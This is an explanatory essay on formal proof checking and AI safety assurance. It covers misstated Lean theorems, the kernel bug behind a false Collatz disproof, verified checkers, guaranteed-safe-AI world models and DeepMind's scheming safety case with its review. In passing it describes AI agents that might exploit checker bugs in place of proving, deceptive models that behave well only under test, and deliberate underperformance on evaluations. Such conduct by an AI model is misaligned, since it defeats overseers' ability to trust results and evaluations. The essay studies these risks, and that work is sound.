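Sometimes the mistake is in the original source. Erdős Problem 75 concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which every large finite part includes many points with no lines between them.

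Aletheia solved the listed problem correctly by applying a theorem from 2020. After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues discovered that Erdős had intended a different problem. The website had accurately copied the statement from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem. Two of his other papers state it correctly.

Another Google DeepMind model solved a stronger version of the problem, after a human repaired one step, using a graph with more than ℵ₁ points. The missing condition was that the graph may have only ℵ₁ points, so this graph does not answer the correct version. Someone could have translated the 1995 paper into Lean word for word and still produced the wrong theorem.

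Problem 124 had two separate faults. Boris Alexeev took the Lean statement from Google DeepMind's collection and proved it with Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic. The statement contained an unintended extra condition. An extra condition normally weakens a theorem by limiting the cases it covers, but Aristotle's proof did not use this one, so the error did no harm.

The other fault was in the problem as listed. Feng and colleagues compare it to the flaw in Problem 75 and say it was easier to spot, because the solution followed trivially from known results. Aristotle had therefore proved the listed statement, with or without the extra condition, but Erdős had meant to ask a different question.

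### Ways to catch a misstatement

One defence is to prove simple facts about each new definition. Trying to prove that 3x² + x + 5 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of that property. Google DeepMind's collection has 2,144 such tests and another 608 general facts about its definitions, which together make up 36% of its statements. Another defence is to try to disprove the statements, which can catch errors that nobody thought to test for.

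People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics also review every contribution. Even so, an audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and no easier than the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could make a prover look more successful than it was.

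It also helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. People who adjust a statement until a proof succeeds may end up proving a different theorem, much as they can adjust axioms until modal collapse disappears. In 2026 mathematicians used statements already in the collection to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. OpenAI did the same for its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

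Readers also have to check which theorem the Lean code proves. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

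### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Since anything follows from False, the fault had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. It did not lie in Lean's axioms either, whereas the contradiction that LEO-II found came from Gödel's axioms.

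Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so it could miss an ill-formed expression there. Lean's usual front end would have rejected the expression, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

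The disproof had also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof used an expression that got past both programs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the copy that accepted the disproof was out of date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

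A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. Adding a second checker helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first checker's. If each independently misses one faulty proof in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000. That calculation does not apply when someone searches for a bug in each checker and builds a proof that exploits both.

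### Comparator and the case for several checkers

The Lean manual's stricter procedure for untrusted proofs uses a tool called Comparator. The trusted statement is in a "challenge" file, with a placeholder where the proof should go. Comparator checks the submitted theorem against this statement, so a submission can't change the meaning of a symbol and then prove an easier theorem that looks the same. It also rejects proofs that use forbidden axioms.

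Comparator still depends on the kernel that rechecks the proof. Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found the bug that Lean fixed on 22 July. A malicious program could exploit that bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe from it. The Collatz bug did affect Comparator, so the release note for the fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

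Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop the method for translating Gödel's modal logic, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the spare doesn't work when the first car breaks down.

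Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Isabelle's kernel has only a few basic principles. Its developers built features such as recursive functions on top of these, where a mistake cannot introduce a contradiction. The kernels of Lean and Rocq include more of these features, and Paulson attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to its handling of recursive functions. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though far fewer than some other systems.

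The evidence since the Collatz episode favours using several checkers. An OpenAI system specialised in security found more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes were found through deliberate attacks, not in proofs that anyone had relied on, so Paulson's remark may still be true. But they show that a second checker can catch errors the first misses. A smaller kernel would also help, and the two approaches can be combined.

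Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI made the problem more urgent. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this in Lean without being told to. Lean's developers nevertheless encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public testing site now has 36.

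Breitner also supervised Anthropic's Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a proof of its reliability. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, provided set theory is consistent. It needs some assumption of this kind because Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself.

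Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the software that compiles or runs it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages' supporting software. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so users still place some trust in that kernel.

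### What people had to read to certify the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take almost 600 days. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

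They used four criteria from Buzzard's post. The formal statement has to be right, the code has to compile, it has to prove that particular statement, and the proof has to be valid. Computers can check the last three, so human judgement was needed mainly for the first.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and gives another complex number. The function equals zero at the negative even integers (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The formal statement, from Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 is harmless, because in ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value there.

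A reader also has to know that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented a formal theory of the function and the statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, which a serious error in the definitions would probably have prevented. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement too.

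The only task left for humans was to check the axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The first says that two statements are equal if each implies the other. The second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.

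Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools, including Comparator, confirmed that its theorem was stated exactly as in Mathlib. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. They worked from an exported copy that could not run code, so a malicious program in the original files could not have interfered. A bug in one checker would not have been enough to get a false proof through.

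Nobody had to understand the 17 million lines for this purpose. If an intermediate result contained the error from Tao's project, with n in place of n^(3/2), the checkers would reject the proof unless the later steps still worked, in which case the error would not matter to the final theorem. A wrong definition matters only if the final statement depends on it, and that statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, while the exported challenge, which contains this statement, four related ones and the Mathlib material they depend on, takes up 0.35 gigabytes.

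Other theorems require much more reading. The company Axiom had its AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

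A Lean check also does not show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though a program might still translate most texts correctly. The mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it.

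## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

A proof that a delivery drone won't hit anyone requires a formal description of things like wind, batteries and pedestrians. No mathematical library defines these, whereas Lean can completely define the numbers that the Riemann hypothesis is about.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) made such descriptions part of a general plan for AI systems that could do great damage. They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in these systems, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it recognises a test. They therefore want developers to supply a mathematical guarantee that the risk is below a stated limit.

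### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee depends on three components. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each one by how much safety it would provide.

| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes what could follow from each of the AI system's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A simplified model with a proof that it is faithful to the laws of physics |
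| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are acceptable | A text in English that another AI interprets | A comprehensive formal definition written by hand |
| Verifier | Checks the system against the specification | Improvised tests | A proved limit on the probability of failure |

In the simplest case, the verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every course of events the world model allows. It then issues the proof as a certificate, which others can check without trusting the developer or the AI.

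This theorem applies to a real flight if what actually happens is something the model allows. The model doesn't have to predict which possibility will occur, so it can include some that may never occur, as a precaution. But if it includes too many, it may become impossible to prove anything useful. For example, no controller can keep a drone on course in a model that allows winds of any strength.

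A guarantee about every course of events is often unrealistic, because a motor can always fail. The formal definition therefore also allows guarantees about probabilities. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions based on everything observed so far. A world model m gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range, for example above 0.999999.

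The model gives a *set* of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. A single distribution can express a known failure rate, such as one motor in 10,000 per flight. But nobody knows how likely a pedestrian is to step to the left, so the model can allow a step left, a step right or no step, and the verifier has to show that the drone is safe in each case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable.

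They also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000 and the drone takes 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The drone may do better, because a wrong model doesn't always cause an accident. But ε has to come from measurement or judgement, and a proof checker can't verify it.

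### An invented example: the drone in the wind

Suppose engineers want to prove that a controller keeps a drone on course from each of 100 starting positions at each of 10 wind levels, from 0 (still air) to 9 (a gale). That makes 1,000 conditions. They find a proof for still air, which covers 100 of them.

Someone then adds an axiom that whatever holds in still air holds at every wind level. With this axiom, the proof covers all 1,000 conditions, and the kernel accepts it.

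Taken literally, the axiom leads to a contradiction, because "the wind level is 0" holds in still air but not in a gale. The engineers notice this and restrict the axiom to statements about staying on course. If C(d, p, w) means that drone d stays on course from position p at wind level w, the axiom becomes:

∀d ∀p ∀w (C(d, p, 0) → C(d, p, w))

This version is consistent, because it is true in a model where wind has no effect on drones. The proof is still valid, and the theorem is the one the engineers wanted. Neither a consistency check nor a careful reading of the theorem would reveal anything wrong.

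However, the axiom applies to every drone, including one with no steering. In still air, an unsteered drone that starts out pointing the right way may stay on course. The engineers can use the prover to check whether such a drone would also stay on course in a gale, and it will find a proof in one step. The conclusion is clearly false, and the proof uses only this axiom, so the axiom must be false.

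Sobel tested Gödel's axioms in the same way, by asking what else they prove, and found that they lead to modal collapse, in which every truth is necessary. The drone axiom has a similar result. If each wind level counts as a possible world, the axiom makes whatever is true of a drone's course in one world true in all of them.

But Sobel's theorem was surprising because none of Scott's axioms looks like modal collapse, whereas the drone axiom practically states the unwanted result. Sobel's proof also did not show which assumption was at fault. Philosophers still disagree about whether modal collapse is false, since no observation can show that a rainy day might have been dry, while the engineers can settle their question by flying an unsteered drone on a windy day.

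They can also remove the axiom and keep the proof for still air, which never used it. It would be better to replace the axiom with premises they can test. Suppose tests show that wind at level w pushes the drone sideways at no more than w metres per second, and that the controller can fully counter a push of up to 6 metres per second. A proof from these premises covers levels 0 to 6 (700 conditions) and doesn't apply to an unsteered drone.

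The drone then needs a wind gauge and a rule against flying above level 6. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for all such systems. If observations conflict with the world model, a simpler backup system should take over and bring the machine to a safe state.

The mistake would be harder to find if the world model had no variable for wind. The proof would then cover every condition in the model, and wind would not appear in any list of axioms. The engineers couldn't express a question about a gale in the formal language, so they couldn't ask the prover about one, and somebody would have to notice that wind was missing.

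### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) had already made a bolder proposal. They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence. In their plan, powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance with agreed rules. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. An AI could write the programs and proofs, but not the proof checker.

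Tegmark and Omohundro mainly argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". This is true, but a proof about the physical world shows that something is impossible only if the world model is right. The attackers who broke Wi-Fi encryption did nothing that the proofs had ruled out, because the real devices didn't meet the proofs' assumptions. The argument therefore also depends on their claim that physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely, which is much more controversial.

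Tegmark and Omohundro support the word "only" with another of Gödel's results, the completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They point out that computers have finitely many states, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

This is reasonable for a computer that the axioms describe completely. For a drone, the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some model of the axioms, which may not resemble the real world. If the axioms leave out the drone's weight, for example, one of their models contains a drone that is too heavy to fly. The real drone could be safe even though its engineers couldn't prove it from those axioms.

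In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the slow work of proving programs correct, and they were right about the progress of automated proof. AI agents have since done much of that work for real software, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The labour of writing proofs was once a strong objection to plans like theirs but is now a much weaker one. Most of the remaining objections concern the world model and the specification.

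### Whether a world model solves the problem or moves it

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, and gave Dalrymple and colleagues feedback on their paper. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that their framework only moves the problem, because developers who offer a proof still have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

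Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. That helps when the faulty belief is written down, as the drone axiom was, but not when the model leaves something out, such as the wind. Someone would notice the omission by thinking directly about what could go wrong, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends, so the framework still needs that work.

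They also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose the part of the world that is easiest to predict, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose. An AI's own model of the world could also be accurate without people being able to read and check it.

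Hatfield-Dodds also objects to verifying the AI itself. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can handle, and treating its rounded arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their framework doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. The verifier can check each output, such as a flight plan, before the drone acts on it.

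Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and replace most neural networks with ordinary programs. They believe networks get their power from how they learn, and once a network has learned a method, other AI tools could extract it and rewrite it as code that people can verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs could match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If they can't, developers will have a strong incentive to keep using the networks, and somebody will still have to deal with their risks.

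### Biology, measurement and changing physics

The most disputed example is DNA synthesis. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an AI that designs biological molecules would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In 2022 a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

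A cautious world model could allow for every effect that biologists can't rule out. But biologists can rule out very little about unfamiliar sequences, so the verifier would have to reject almost all of them, including useful ones.

Defenders of the framework reply that they can start with a narrower guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and Tegmark and Omohundro describe secure hardware that checks a cryptographic signature before a device acts. A synthesis machine with that hardware could refuse any sequence that a regulator hadn't signed. The proof would then be about signatures and electronics, so it wouldn't need a model of the human body.

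This is a good answer to the claim that formal methods are useless against biological threats, but it doesn't support the stronger proposal. The regulator still has to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. The critics are responding to something Dalrymple and colleagues did propose, since they also list a more ambitious application in which an AI would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

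Even a perfect model of biology would need data about the particular body or cell in question. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They propose estimating such facts from data and allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Critics think this understates the difficulty. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

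For some systems, a proof needs very little data. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring keeps the same total energy, so its starting energy limits how far it can ever move, and nobody has to track its position. Engineers can also prove a result for a whole range of starting positions, so a rough measurement is enough. But nobody has found a comparable shortcut for predicting how a new virus will affect a body or how a rumour will affect an election.

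An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a safety proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply convincingly that current theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The harder problem is that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell or a crowd from those theories.

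### Defining harm

A specification for a general-purpose AI would probably have to forbid harm, which is a vague term. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a trial definition. They give each outcome a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and choose a default utility that represents what would normally happen. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

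Suppose a medical AI advises against an antibiotic, and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The advice was harmful if the default, meaning the utility this patient could normally expect, is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. The verifier would work equally well with either number, so somebody has to choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

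One alternative is to specify something that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure. This can fail when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy the specification. For example, a hospital AI that has to keep reported injuries low could discourage people from reporting them.

A cautious specification is safer. For example, a rule that the drone must stay at least 20 metres from any person is much easier to state than a rule against harm, and it prevents collisions with people without defining injury. But it also forbids many harmless flights, and it doesn't prevent a drone from distracting a driver 30 metres away. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended, but they point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do.

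They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates disagree. If one version of the drone rule counts people inside parked cars and another doesn't, an AI could describe a flight that only the second version permits, and a person could decide whether to allow it. AI provers have exposed many misstated theorems, which suggests this kind of help can work. However, mathematicians could usually compare those theorems with a written source or an accepted definition. There is no such standard for "harm", and if the same AI writes and criticises a specification, it may make the same mistake twice.

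### ARIA's programme in 2026

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple first led the programme, which originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. By April 2025, nine teams across the UK were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

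In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for specialised AI to tools for modelling and verification.

It also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. The round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the round was dropped because high-risk AI had become openly available sooner than expected. Existing projects of this kind will run to their scheduled end.

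Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

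ARIA's stated reasons for moving away from physical systems were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not a failure of world models. Energy grids and clinical trials are still among the possible later applications. But the programme will now mainly test the framework where it is easiest to apply. Formal rules already define a program's behaviour, so its world model can be far more exact than a model of a patient or a city. Success there would show that AI can make verification much less laborious, but it would be little evidence that anyone can build an adequate model of biology or society.

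According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams are developing languages for world models that include every relevant possibility, even if they also include some that can't happen. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann also lists a problem that no improvement to the world model would solve. Someone who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

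## Safety cases for frontier AI: premises that rest on evidence

Developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, have no world model from which to prove their models safe. They write their safety cases in ordinary English, and most of the premises rest on test results and expert judgement. Someone could still translate the argument into formal logic and have a machine check it. Safety engineers were debating whether this is worth doing long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model.

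### The debate about formal logic

Rushby (2014), in *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation*, writes that safety cases serve two purposes, reasoning and communication. For reasoning, the argument should come close to the standard of a mathematical proof, even if its premises are uncertain. For communication, people must be able to grasp the main idea, explore the details and challenge them. Rushby thinks software should help with both because safety cases are so large and complex.

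Formal logic is good at exposing missing premises. Suppose a railway's safety case goes from "the brakes passed every test" to "the brakes will always stop the train within the distance the signals allow". A proof checker won't accept this step until somebody adds a premise connecting the two, such as "the tests covered every condition in which the train will run". A reviewer who reads that premise may notice that every test took place on dry track.

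In 2015 Patrick Graydon surveyed the proposals for formal safety arguments and doubted that anyone had shown the benefits to be worth the cost. Formal notation also limits who can read an argument. A brake engineer who can't read logic might miss the premise about test conditions, which they are best placed to challenge.

Rushby's argument explains how formal logic could help, but showing that it does requires comparing formal and informal cases. The Tokeneer study is some evidence for Rushby's view, because proving the security properties exposed conditions that the original specification had left out. But that specification was already close to mathematics, whereas most of a safety case for an AI model is about what test results mean.

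### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby later developed Assurance 2.0, a method that treats the evidence separately from the argument. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that its claim must be true if the smaller claims below it are. Each step has a side condition that justifies it. If a train is judged safe because its brakes and doors are safe, the side condition is that nothing else, such as a fire, could cause serious harm.

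Engineers weigh the evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Fifty good stops on dry track would be almost as likely if the brakes failed in the rain, so they are weak evidence that the brakes work in all weather.

Reviewers also search for defeaters. The developers must either answer each one or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) explains as confidence that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. People have to judge whether a doubt is credible and whether the search has gone on long enough.

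### How doubts add up

The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. A statement's uncertainty here is its chance of being false, so a statement with a 99% chance of being true has an uncertainty of 1%.

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. The chance of a false conclusion is therefore at most the chance that some premise is false, which is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false.

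If an argument has 20 premises and each is 99% likely to be true, its conclusion could be as little as 80% likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For the conclusion to be at least 99% likely however the premises are related, each premise would need to be 99.95% likely.

A credibility threshold that seems strict for one premise can be much too low for an argument that depends on 20. Anyone who accepts every premise above the threshold and then reasons as if they were all certain can therefore be overconfident in the conclusion.

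The bound also reflects only the doubts that someone has included in the premises' probabilities. An engineer who has never thought about rain might assign 99% probability to the premise about the brakes after fifty good stops. The bound would then be too optimistic, and recalculating it would not reveal the mistake.

Doubts add up like this when a conclusion needs every premise. But when several independent pieces of evidence support one premise, each can reduce the doubt that the others leave.

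Some researchers want software to combine safety evidence automatically. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim about a component. The record would contain a score, how it was measured and a link to the evidence. When engineers combined components, the software would use fixed rules to calculate scores for the whole system, and would block its release if it missed a required score.

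Those rules are also premises and can be false. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and Zhao suggests that a cautious rule would give the pair the lower score, 0.6. Suppose each score is the share of questions a model answers correctly under attack, and the pair succeeds only when both models are right. Out of ten questions, the first model could get two wrong and the second could get four different ones wrong. The pair would then answer only four correctly and score 0.4, the lowest score Adams's bound allows.

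A proof assistant would catch a different problem in the same proposal. One formula, for a system that looks up documents before it answers, makes accurate data and reliable searches *necessary* for the system to count as truthful, but the release check treats them as *sufficient*. The proof assistant would reject that inference. If somebody reversed the formula, the proof would pass, even though a system with accurate documents can still write a false sentence about them.

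### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Because it is hard to show that a model has the right goals, they argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm even if it had the wrong ones.

The argument is about two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings, using them to achieve something, and looking for more. In outline, the argument is:

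1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

If H stands for being able to cause severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the premises are H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, and the conclusion is ¬H. The argument is valid, and a proof assistant would confirm it immediately.

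Premise 1 rests on a comparison with human employees and an appeal to expert opinion. For premise 2, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and reported that the model did poorly.

Premise 2 needs only one of the abilities to be missing, so the argument can tolerate a mistake about the other. Suppose the tests justify 80% confidence that the model lacks stealth and 80% that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is right. But they may not be independent. If the model deliberately did badly on all the tests, for example, both judgements could be wrong at once, and the second would provide no extra assurance.

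### The outside review

Barrett and colleagues published a review of this safety case in April 2026. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Two of them later went through the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team aimed to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the developers' natural bias towards their own conclusion.

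The reviewers relied on published documents, apart from DeepMind's clarification of what its main claim meant. Bloomfield co-wrote the review and helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review isn't an independent test of the method.

They found that several important terms had no precise definition:

- **Severe harm.** The safety case gives no threshold. The reviewers chose their own, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
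- **Internal deployment.** This could mean use within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.
- **The AI model.** The claim could be about the model alone or about the model together with its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers drew up a system with 11 components and found that DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself.
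- **Top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.** Premises 1 and 2 both depend on where these thresholds lie.

The main claim is also broader than the argument for it. Most of DeepMind's text is about severe harm through scheming, but the conclusion in its argument diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm at all. A model could also cause harm by mistake, which would require neither stealth nor awareness.

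Barrett and colleagues also object that one of the two abilities might be enough. Premise 1 would then become H → (S ∨ A), and premise 2 would have to rule out both abilities. A model finder could show that the original conclusion no longer follows, by describing a system that has stealth, lacks awareness and can cause severe harm. It could not determine whether any real system is like that.

### The premise about human oversight

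DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth relied on the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this premise. The reviewers looked for these and found only a short paragraph stating that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

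Barrett and colleagues point out that applying this to an AI model requires three assumptions: that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, that companies watch AI models at least as closely as employees, and that the models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind had already raised doubts about the last two. For example, its models might work much faster than people, and the company might have a financial incentive to supervise them less.

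The reviewers offered two main counterexamples to the premise about humans. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls failed without anyone using stealth.

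The CrowdStrike outage exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion loss threshold, so by their definition it is a counterexample to the premise as the diagram states it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount, so it is not one.

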